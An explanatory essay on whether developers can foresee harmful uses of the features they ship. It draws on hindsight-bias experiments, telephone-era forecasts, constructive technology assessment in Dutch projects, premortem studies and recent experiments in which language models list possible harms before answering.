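# Can developers foresee harmful uses of the features they ship?

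## What it means to foresee a harmful use

Users of software, devices and AI models regularly put new features to uses that the designers never had in mind. Most of these uses are harmless, but a few are harmful. Twitter's retweet button, for example, made it as easy to pass on abuse as to pass on a joke. When a feature is used harmfully, developers often say that nobody could have predicted it. This is sometimes true, but checking it takes care, partly because people who already know about a harm are poor judges of how foreseeable it was.

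### Emergent use and foreseeable misuse

An *emergent use* of a feature is one that its designers did not plan and that appears once many people have the feature. "Emergent" has a similar sense in management research. In *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, Orlikowski and Hofman distinguished the changes that managers anticipate when they bring in new technology from the emergent changes that arise along the way, and argued that managers cannot anticipate every change.

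In a hypothetical case, a bank adds a notes field to its payment app so that customers can write "rent" or "pizza" next to a transfer. A woman has blocked her former partner's number and email address. He sends her one cent at a time, with a threat in each note. The app works as the engineers built it, but he is using it for a purpose they didn't intend. This differs from a malfunction, such as a bug that sends money to the wrong account, and from harm caused by using a product as intended. The Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms* (2024), a post by a task force of computing researchers, gives an example of harm from intended use in which lenders understood how mortgage approval systems could raise profits, but not how they could widen inequality in access to money.

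Developers can still predict a harmful use that they didn't plan. Nobody at the bank planned the threats, but somebody may well have mentioned the possibility in a design meeting.

*Article 3*(13) of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the provider partly determines what counts as misuse. The definition is also somewhat circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage in the preamble, is a little more helpful, referring to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. Regulators and courts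 will have to decide how predictable behaviour must be to count as "readily" predictable.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, lawmakers have postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that deployers, the organisations that use a provider's system, have a lighter duty and do not have to anticipate novel malicious uses of autonomous agents.

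The terms "emergent use" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" overlap, but only the second depends on what the provider ought to have expected, which is what people disagree about after a harm. Whether a use is emergent depends on what the designers planned and what users then did.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made a serious argument that developers often cannot foresee harmful uses. It is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his observation that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

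*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today anyone can see those problems, but cars are hard to change because so many other technologies have grown up around them and would have to change too.

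Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve this problem. He advised developers to make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. Croy liked the advice but objected that it requires some ability to predict. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot decide how much to spend or which mistakes to guard against. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could budget for monitoring it. Croy thought that some prediction is usually possible, though how much varies. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

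The dilemma gives developers a weaker excuse for a new feature of a familiar technology than for a new technology. Few product features are as new as the car was in 1908. People have sent threats by letter, telephone, email and text message, so a designer who recognises the notes field as another way to send messages already knows much of what will go wrong with it. A feature is also easier to remove than a whole technology. An engineer can take out a notes field in an afternoon, at least until millions of people rely on it and the decision is no longer the engineer's to make.

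### Hindsight bias

People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of finding every harm obvious once it has happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines it as people's tendency to think an outcome was easier to predict than it was, once they know what happened. The classic evidence comes from three experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

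In the first, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably knew little about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

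Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four different events and several groups of students. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than students who had read no outcome. On average, the gap was 10.8 percentage points and the odds roughly doubled. In one run, students who had read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read of a British victory gave them 57.2%. The odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for anyone who has to judge a rare harm.

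Telling people to set aside their knowledge of the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and answered as they would have if they had not known it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. A journalist or investigator who asks what a design team should have foreseen faces a similar task.

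Ten points is not an enormous difference, and these were students judging obscure events from a single paragraph. Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed to matter. Students who read that the British had won gave more importance to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Students who read of a Gurka victory gave it slightly less. Similarly, after a harm has occurred, one line in a long list of worries in a company's files can come to look like *the* warning.

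People can also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various results were. When they tried to recall their estimates weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the results they believed had happened.

In cases of misuse, only a document written before the harm, such as a memo, a test report or a critic's article, counts as evidence of foresight. A designer's later regret does not count, however sincere, because the designer may be remembering a worry that was fainter at the time or absent. A later claim that nobody could have known is equally suspect, because the person making it has a reason to avoid blame. One weakness of this rule is that the lack of an earlier document proves little, because companies keep most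 of their internal papers private.

Roese and Vohs think it entirely proper to use hindsight in planning what to do next. But it is a mistake to judge past decisions by it, and many countries' laws prohibit this by letting courts judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

### Scoring foresight

With dated predictions, one can count hits, misses and false alarms. A *hit* is a predicted harm that occurred. A *miss* is a harm that occurred but that nobody had predicted, and a *false alarm* is a predicted harm that did not occur.

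Suppose the bank's reviewers list 20 ways customers might abuse the notes field. Two years later, the bank has recorded 10 kinds of abuse, 6 of which are on the list. The reviewers have 6 hits, 4 misses and 14 false alarms. They predicted 60% of the recorded kinds of abuse (6 of 10), and 30% of their predictions came true (6 of 20).

Either figure can mislead without the other. Reviewers can raise the share of harms they foresee by listing 200 harms instead of 20, but the share of their predictions that come true will probably fall sharply, and the list will be too long for the engineers to use. Whether it is poor for only 30% of predictions to come true depends on the consequences of the errors. If it takes an hour to look into a worry, and a miss means that people receive threats, then 14 false alarms are a small burden. Some of the 14 may not be errors. If the reviewers foresaw that fraudsters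 would put links to fake websites in the notes, and the engineers therefore blocked links, the prediction is counted as a false alarm because the harm never occurred.

Being vague is an easier way to score well. If the reviewers had written only "some customers may misuse the notes field", they would have scored 100% on both measures, because all 10 harms would fall under that one prediction and it would have come true. But no engineer could act on it. The same thing happens in real data. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings. In that comparison, 50% of incidents were missing from the filings if the type of risk had to match, and 26% were missing if a mention of any AI harm was enough.

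A count also does not show where things went wrong. For that, four questions are useful in every case:

1. Did anyone imagine the harm?
2. Did they describe it specifically enough to act on?
3. Did they give it the right weight?
4. Did anyone act on it?

Suppose a bank is reviewing a payment feature that lets senders attach notes. If a reviewer lists "harassment" as a risk, the bank has foreseen the general kind of harm but probably not the specific use. "A blocked ex-partner will send tiny payments for the sake of the note" is specific enough to suggest a remedy, such as hiding notes from senders whom the recipient has blocked. Whether the reviewers gave the risk enough weight is the hardest part to judge fairly, because that judgment is especially prone to hindsight bias. It should be based on what the reviewers could have known then, including how common harassment was on similar services.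 The bank may also have foreseen the specific use, weighed the risk correctly and launched anyway, because a fix would have delayed the release.

"Nobody could have predicted it" answers only the first question. Where the failure came at the fourth, better prediction would have changed nothing.

Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because harms that someone foresaw and prevented leave very little trace. Imagine 100 features, each open to one serious misuse. Reviewers spot 70 of the misuses, and engineers design them out. The other 30 reach the public, journalists write about them, and some of the designers express regret in interviews. A reader who knows only the press coverage will conclude that reviewers miss everything, even though they caught 70%. We can therefore use famous regrets to learn how a harm got past people, and at which of the four questions, but not to estimate how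 often reviews succeed.

### The phrase "unintended consequences"

Developers usually describe a harm they did not want as an unintended consequence. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) argues that the phrase often works as an excuse. The paper traces it to a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert Merton, which used the word "unanticipated" in its title. Later writers replaced this with "unintended" and treated the words as synonyms, and so lost sight of the consequences that people anticipate, do not want, and accept anyway. Parvin and Pollock give an example based on several conversations they have had. A critic tells an enthusiast for computer-controlled city traffic that the system would allow mass surveillance and be open to hacking. He shrugs and says, "There are always unintended consequences," even though she has just predicted these.

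The Computing Community Consortium's task force makes the related charge that many harms are "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward employees for writing code with immediate benefits, so few people spend much time on what could go wrong, and developers seldom talk to those whom the product will affect. The task force holds developers responsible for the effects they should have foreseen, whether or not they did. Besides ignorance and error, Merton had already listed a similar cause, "the imperious immediacy of interest", where a person cares so much about the immediate result that they don't consider other consequences.

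This is a good objection to how people use the phrase, but given the evidence, I don't think it is a good objection to the phrase itself.

The trouble comes from treating "unintended" as if it meant "unanticipated", which writers can avoid. The reference article *Unintended Consequences* distinguishes the two. People may suspect an effect, or know that it is likely, without intending it, and what they knew matters in deciding who is responsible. Engineers also use the phrase "unintended consequences" to get colleagues to look ahead. A proposal from the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) for investigating whether an innovation will have unintended consequences starts by asking for relevant historical analogies, a question that would have helped the bank. Parvin and Pollock concede in their closing lines that attention to how people use and misuse the term could start a better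 conversation.

Calling every harmful use "negligence" would assume that the developer should have foreseen it, even in cases where an observer who knows the outcome is badly placed to judge. "Unintended" refers only to purpose, so a bank can truthfully say that it did not intend the threats even if a memo in its files describes them.

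## Technology assessment of the telephone and of three Dutch projects

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely social effects, usually to inform policy. Researchers in the United States began to practise it in the 1960s. It is hard to judge how accurate assessments are, because the effects can take decades to appear and few people go back to check. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did so in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1982), which compares what people had expected of the telephone with what happened.

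### Early predictions about the telephone

Pool's group looked at predictions from 1876, the year of Alexander Graham Bell's patent, up to the Second World War. Some came from the people who built the telephone system, and others from journalists, reformers and scholars. With a century of hindsight, the group asked which predictions had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. They were troubled that historians, social scientists and journalists had produced very few serious analyses of what the telephone did to society.

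Elon University summarises the predictions in Pool's book, and many of them resemble predictions about the internet. People expected the telephone to take business from the post office, let workers move out of the cities, help doctors and fire crews, and bring world peace. Some also expected harmful uses. They thought the telephone would help criminals, and they worried about privacy. The worry about privacy was justified, because switchboard operators and neighbours who shared a "party line" listened in on calls.

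People also made opposite predictions. Some thought the telephone would defeat crime, and others thought it would increase it. The writer Graham Rayman describes a similar split over politics, with some people fearing that the telephone would give a repressive government a line into every home and others hoping it would free Americans to criticise the government. When forecasters predict both outcomes, somebody is likely to be right, so a historian who quotes only the correct predictions will make people of the time seem better at forecasting than they were.

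The builders of the telephone system made better predictions than the commentators on some points. Journalists and reformers, not the system's developers or experts in law enforcement, predicted that telephones would defeat crime. In 1878 Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company and described wires running from homes and shops to a central office, where staff could connect any two of them. Telephone companies later built roughly that system.

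But the builders had an advantage unrelated to insight, because they could help bring about what they predicted. Pool thought the early expectation of cheap, universal service was a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company that expects every household to want a telephone runs wires down every street, and then households get telephones. Developers don't have this advantage when they predict misuse, because other people decide whether to misuse the product.

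Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, describes how the early telephone companies also took some time to see that they could make money from customers chatting. They sold their service as a practical tool for businesses and households, and tried to discourage customers from using it to chat. Chatting was a harmless emergent use.

Many people expected the telephone to become something like radio. Bell impressed the judges at an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876 by transmitting Hamlet's soliloquy. In Hungary, the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in 1893 that carried stock prices by day and concerts in the evening. It gained more than 6,000 subscribers, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. The idea was sensible until radio arrived and did the same thing better.

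In 1891 the engineer John J. Carty wrote that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, and predicted that a world telephone system would join all peoples in one brotherhood. He was right only about the technology, which seems to be the usual pattern. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it.

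This result should worry a company that relies on its engineers to predict how a feature will affect people. It is weaker evidence about organised assessment, which did not exist as a practice in the years that Wise studied. A hit rate below half is also better than it sounds. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls an example of Pool's in which three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A forecaster should predict the third outcome but expect to be wrong, because the other two have a combined probability of 60%.

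The predictions are difficult to judge even with hindsight. Pool, quoted in American Heritage, wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction." Rayman reports that the historian Claude Fischer studied how Americans used the telephone up to the mid-twentieth century and concluded that nobody could prove its supposed social effects had occurred. Fischer thought the telephone was a convenience, more like the washing machine than like fire. If Fischer is right, nobody can say whether the telephone broke up home life, as some people had expected.

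Predictions of misuse are easier to score than predictions of changes in home life, because a threatening call has a victim and a date. Neither Elon University's list of predictions nor Rayman's includes threatening calls, a striking omission given that world peace was listed. Both lists are short summaries, so somebody may well have predicted such calls.

### How constructive technology assessment works

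In 1984 the Dutch government called for a new approach to technology assessment. In the conventional approach, experts study the probable effects of a technology that engineers have already designed, often using complex models, and report their findings so that politicians can make policy. Schot, a Dutch historian of technology, argues that experts who work this way have been poor at predicting social responses and unexpected consequences. Some developers came to see technology assessment as "technology harassment". Participatory technology assessment adds the views of the public, but it too starts from a finished design.

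*Constructive technology assessment* (CTA) brings users, critics and regulators into the design process. The people who will live with a product may notice problems that its designers do not, early enough for the designers to fix them. CTA is therefore one response to the Collingridge dilemma, since it is meant to help people find problems sooner.

Asking customers for their opinion is not the same thing. Schot gives the example of car "clinics", where manufacturers invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire. If the questions are only about comfort, speed and acceleration, the drivers will seem to want only more of those. Outsiders also need to talk with the designers. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic jams and came up with several feasible traffic systems, but the engineers who designed the city's traffic system did not take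 part, which for Schot defeats the purpose of CTA.

Practitioners later developed a four-step procedure, mainly for nanotechnology. An analyst first finds out who is developing what, what they promise, and which choices are becoming hard to reverse. The analyst does this partly by spending time among the developers, and has to earn a place there by telling them things they find useful, including criticism. Suppose the bank with the payment app tried CTA before adding its notes field. The analyst might learn that rival apps are adding social features, and that the engineers plan to print the notes on customers' statements, which would make the field harder to remove later.

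The analyst then writes several *socio-technical scenarios*, stories about how a technology and people's responses to it might shape each other. In one, the bank's customers start using tiny payments as a free messaging service, harassers do the same, and a regulator orders the bank to add a blocking tool. A scenario has to be plausible enough for the developers to take it seriously and awkward enough to make them think.

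Next, developers and outsiders discuss the scenarios in a workshop. CTA researchers call someone pushing a project an "enactor", because that person sees the world in terms of what helps or hinders the project. A "comparative selector" looks at the project from outside and weighs it against the alternatives. An organisation can play both roles at different times. Greenpeace Germany, normally an outside critic, once worked with scientists and a company to produce an environmentally friendly fridge. At the bank's workshop, the product team would be the enactors. Someone from a women's shelter might be one of the selectors, and would probably recognise the notes field at once as a way around a blocked number.

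Finally, the developers are meant to apply what they have learned to the design, but nobody can make them do so. Practitioners describe the workshop as a "soft intervention", and the bank's product team could take part and still ship the app unchanged.

Schot proposes three criteria for judging such an exercise. *Anticipation* means participants look for social effects early and keep looking, because unforeseen effects will continue to appear after launch. It works best when the design is still easy to change. Schot mentions a disposal site designed to allow later changes, which gave the designers and social groups time to negotiate what would count as safe.

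*Reflexivity* is the ability to treat designing a technology and designing its social effects as one process, and to act on that view. For example, an engineer who considers harassment the responsibility of customer service lacks this ability.

*Social learning* happens on two levels. In first-order learning, developers find out what users and regulators want and connect it to features of the design, as when the bank discovers that customers would like longer notes. In second-order learning, the participants question those wants, as when the bank begins to wonder whether a payment needs a note at all.

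None of the three criteria concerns whether a prediction comes true, so a group could do well on all of them and be wrong about every effect it discussed.

### Schot's three Dutch cases

Schot applied the criteria to three Dutch efforts from the 1980s and 1990s. One was the work of the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which the government set up in 1986. NOTA did much to develop CTA and recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its money on studying impacts. It also ran a project called PRISMA to encourage companies to adopt cleaner technology. Some of the companies began to consider environmental effects in their designs and to measure them continually, and government ministries shifted their emphasis from treating pollution to preventing it.

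PRISMA helped companies anticipate pollution, but it did much less to help them anticipate how people would respond to their products, because the companies did not involve users or environmental groups in the design. The project's staff used a checklist of barriers to change that separated technical from social matters, and increasingly concentrated on small fixes that companies could easily adopt. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA turned towards serving Parliament and public debate, took the name Rathenau Institute, and largely gave up CTA.

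The Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme began in 1993, and at least one of its main initiators planned it as CTA from the start. It aimed to make production and consumption between 10 and 50 times as eco-efficient, which its planners thought was necessary to meet consumer demand over the next 50 years. Users and citizens took no part in most of its projects. The managers needed concrete technical options to attract businesses, which were the only source of lasting funds, and they also believed in technical fixes. A small separate programme studied the social and cultural questions, so that this work could not disrupt the other projects.

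One project in the programme did follow CTA principles. It looked for new protein foods that could replace meat, with support from the companies Gist Brocades and Unilever. Representatives of consumers, supermarkets, environmental groups, universities, companies and ministries met three times and agreed on minimum standards for such foods. The process revealed that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, which helped redirect their research. But the participants never discussed what people value in food and treated eating habits as fixed, which is a serious gap in a plan to replace meat.

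In the third case, nobody used the term CTA. The government had just forced through an unpopular freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany, and in 1996 it set aside a year for public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour. Estimates of the extra land required ran from zero to 2,000 hectares. The organisers concluded that people generally agreed on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. The environmental and other non-governmental groups disagreed, saying that the harbour companies were wasting land because it was cheaper to expand than to clean up polluted ground.

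Schot rates the harbour debate highest of the three. The participants kept anticipating effects as the plans developed, and controversy forced them to re-examine their assumptions about the need for expansion. They proposed ferries, underground pipelines for goods, and bicycle buses. The government decided to build the harbour, but also ordered studies of its consequences and of whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out of the open discussions and commented afterwards. In a survey, 71% of the participants said that citizens had little influence on the outcome.

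All three efforts helped people imagine effects, and the protein and harbour projects also made some of those effects specific enough to act on. The efforts differed most on the last of the four questions, whether anyone acted. Schot does not check any of the forecasts against later events, so his cases don't show how many were right. He also helped develop CTA and judged it by criteria he had proposed himself, though he is frank about its failures and calls CTA efforts fragile.

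### The French vine trial

In France, researchers and local people worked together carefully and productively to design a field trial of genetically modified vines at the national agricultural research institute's station in Colmar. Five years later, in August 2010, critics of genetically modified organisms destroyed the plots.

The exercise had some value, because the participants improved the design of the trial. But participants in a workshop cannot make promises on behalf of people outside it. Even if they agree on how to plant modified vines safely, that will not satisfy someone who thinks nobody should plant them.

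The problem is worse for harmful uses of a product, because stalkers and fraudsters will not send a representative to a meeting, as environmental groups will. The organisers have to invite people who know how stalkers and fraudsters behave, such as victims, support workers and fraud investigators.

### Whether an anticipation has to be accurate

At a workshop in Tokyo in 2000, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that no one can predict a technology's future impacts, so people might as well give up on technology assessment. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann holds that responsible innovation does not need knowledge of the future. If Nordmann is right, giving up on technology assessment could be a mistake even if Rosenberg is right about prediction.

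Arie Rip and Douglas Robinson, two leading practitioners of CTA, answer Rosenberg by pointing out that what is happening in a field now makes some developments easier and others harder, which gives an analyst some basis for anticipating them. They add that an anticipation can be useful without being correct, as with a self-negating prophecy, a prediction that people prevent from coming true by acting on it.

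Rosenberg's position is too strong. Wise found that predictions of effects were less accurate than predictions of technologies, not that they were useless. The point about self-negating prophecies is right, but such warnings still depend on a conditional prediction. The bank's reviewers warned about fake websites, which led the engineers to block links in payment notes. That warning was useful only if fraudsters would have posted such links had the engineers not blocked them.

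A wrong prediction can sometimes help by luck. The bank might build a tool for hiding notes because it expects advertising, and then find that customers need it against harassment. This is a good reason to prefer remedies that work against several kinds of misuse. Accuracy still matters, though, because a team with limited time can only choose which scenarios to prepare for by judging which are likely.

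Saying that anticipations need not be correct also risks making it impossible for any outcome to count as a failure of CTA. If a predicted harm does not appear, the forecaster can claim to have prevented it, and if it does appear, the forecaster can say that the workshop was about learning.

### What would show that CTA works

Schot writes that CTA should eventually lead to technologies that are more widely acceptable and have fewer adverse effects. To test this claim, researchers would compare similar projects with and without CTA, ideally choosing at random which projects get it, and record the harms over the following years. For a single prediction, a natural comparison may be enough. If one bank blocks links in payment notes, a similar bank does not, and fraudsters send large numbers of links through the second bank's notes, the first bank's reviewers were very probably right about the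 risk.

A more modest test is whether an exercise changed the design. To apply it, researchers would need the plans from before and after the workshop and a record of who raised which problem. The protein project comes closest to passing, since the developers had neglected taste and texture and then changed their research. Schot also says that the harbour studies would never have happened without the open planning process. He may be right, but he has no similar harbour project without open planning to compare it with. The rest of the evidence is mostly participants' reports, for instance that they understood the issues better and felt more competent to deal with them in future, which people often say after a well-run meeting.

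Together, these cases are fair evidence that outsiders can get developers to notice a problem and sometimes fix it, but they provide almost no evidence of how many harms CTA prevents.

### Software and AI models

The exercises above dealt with cleaner production, food, a harbour, vines and nanotechnology. No well-documented CTA exercise seems to have examined a software feature or an AI model before its release. Software should suit the method well in one respect, because engineers can change an app far more easily than a harbour.

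Time and secrecy are the more likely obstacles. The debate in Rotterdam took a year, which few software companies would accept, but the protein group met only three times, and a company could find time for that. It may be less willing to show a women's shelter a feature that its competitors have not yet seen.

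## What experiments show about premortems

A company that cannot spare a year for public debate, or does not want outsiders to see an unreleased feature, can still hold a *premortem*. The team assumes that its project has already failed and writes down why. This takes half a day at most and needs no outsiders. Premortems are also much easier to test than constructive technology assessment, and researchers have run several experiments on them. However, most of these experiments concern plans that might fail, and many harmful features succeed at what they were designed to do, as Twitter's retweet button did.

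### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in a magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason for the failure, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention. Starting with the project manager, team members take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

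In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing to give advanced algorithms to planners of military air campaigns. One member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting. During the premortem, he said that one of the algorithms would not fit easily on some of the laptops in the field, so the software would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The algorithm's developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

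In this story, one person already knew about the problem and others already had the solution. Nobody had to predict anything new, and the premortem got them to speak. Klein seems to see getting people to speak as the main purpose of a premortem. In an interview in McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, he called it "a sneaky way to get people to do contrarian, devil's advocate thinking".

A premortem should therefore help most when somebody on the team knows about a possible harm and is keeping quiet. It cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. The bank's product team, for example, may not know how abusers get around a blocked number. Contractors at US nuclear sites suggest a partial remedy in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), which is to invite a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. For the notes field, the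 best wild card might again be someone from a women's shelter.

### The claim of a 30% improvement

Probably the best-known claim about premortems, which appears in Klein's article, is wrong. Klein writes that people who treat a future event as if it were already past become 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. He attributes this finding to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the only research the article cites.

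In *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, Collins points out that Mitchell and her colleagues counted reasons but did not assess their quality. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. The extra reasons might have been the best or the worst on the list, so the experiment does not show that treating an event as certain helps people identify reasons "correctly."

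Other writers have changed the claim further. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, writes that the technique improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30%. A management textbook from Saylor Academy attributes the 30% to "imagining what could go wrong". That description leaves out the certainty about the outcome that produced the difference. Asking what *could* go wrong is closer to what the comparison group did.

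Another reason for caution is that the premortem deliberately uses the same tendency that misled Fischhoff's students. People who are told that a project failed may find it easy to explain a failure that was never going to happen. A team can check each reason afterwards, but a longer list takes more checking and is only better if some of the additions are real risks.

### Effects on confidence

Several experiments have tested the premortem directly, most often by measuring its effect on confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Collins reports that the students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. They also gained the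 most confidence after thinking of solutions.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a plan for responding to a suspected security breach at their university. Some students assumed that the plan had failed (the premortem group), others assumed that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's confidence differed from the control group's. In a second experiment with 43 students, it made no significant difference whether people did the premortem alone or with a group.

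Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A team that rightly gives its plan a 90% chance of working, and then gives it 70% after a premortem, has become less accurate. People tend to be overconfident about plans, so lowering their confidence will often help. But a confidence rating doesn't measure whether anyone has noticed the right problem. The bank's team might lose confidence in the notes field because they fear that customers will ignore it, without foreseeing that someone will use it to send threats.

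A larger set of studies gives more reason for doubt. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people recruited online. Of these, 937 predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves a health goal and 85 solved anagrams. Some participants imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise.

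The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But the people who did it blamed more of their imagined failure on causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They also did no more than the others to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the results may not carry over to a team reviewing a product. If they do, they count against using premortems to prevent misuse, because misuse always has an outside cause, such as the man who chose to send the threats. A team that writes only "abusive customers" has given a true reason that it can do nothing about. A useful reason would include the part the team controls, which is that the app delivers notes from people the recipient has blocked.

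### Effects on plans and performance

Army cadets seem to have gained more from premortems than participants in the online studies did. *Premortem light* describes a trial in which about 50 cadets worked in teams on six field exercises that required planning. Each team used a quick version of the premortem for half of the exercises and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and took no longer overall. The cadets may have gained more because they were working on a shared plan that they then had to carry out themselves. A product team is in a similar position until launch, but after that the users decide what happens.

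The most informative experiment for judging foresight is Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's (2016), because the researchers knew what had gone wrong in a real case. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then received the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

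A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The panel also checked which risks matched the "black swans" in the historical case, serious surprises that the original planners had missed. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at identifying the black swans.

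This is much better evidence of foresight than a count of reasons, because a match with a black swan is a correct prediction. The evidence is still fairly thin. With four to six people per team, 101 participants make only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on one case. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop (2018) describes the premortem as superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them. The torpedo's surprises were also problems for the project itself, such as a fuse that didn't work, which anyone, including the engineers, would count as a failure.

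EFCOG's report covers the most premortems, 39 at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Each took about three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, or 32 per premortem on average. Projects later entered 425 risks in their official registers, and 313 of those (74%) came from premortems.

The 74% is the share of worries in the risk register that came from the premortem. It doesn't measure how many of them came true. The premortem also went first, so a later review could get credit only for risks that the premortem had missed. Almost any reasonable method would do well if it went first. The report does show that a team can produce a long list of usable risks in an afternoon, which is useful to know for a company that is short of time.

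### Premortems with language models

Researchers have begun to give similar instructions to AI models. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list the possible harms of an answer, work out their consequences, and then write the answer to avoid them. They tested this on 2,652 harmful requests concerning finance, law and medicine, and had three other models rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The average rating for one model, Qwen-3-8B, fell from 3.12 to 2.02. A prompt with an explicit safety instruction but no list of harms lowered it to 2.39, about two thirds of that improvement.

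*SIMMER* (2026) describes a similar instruction for planning. Across 100 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote plans with an average of about 1.5 fewer failures when it had to consider possible failures first. Irreversible failures, the rarest kind, fell by 0.18 from an average of 0.55 per plan.

Both results are encouraging about the quality of a single answer or plan, but they are much weaker evidence about predicting misuse of a product. In the first experiment, the user had already typed the harmful request, so the model only had to identify what was wrong with it. A reviewer of a new feature also has to imagine who might misuse it and how.

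*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. A model wrote many separate forecasts for 15 real events, such as a possible airline bankruptcy, and the researchers extracted the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. Another model, which had not seen the forecasts, tried to predict those questions from 11 different prompts, one of them a premortem. The researchers then grouped equivalent questions. Only 39.9% of the groups contained both a predicted question and an actual one, compared with 70.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random.

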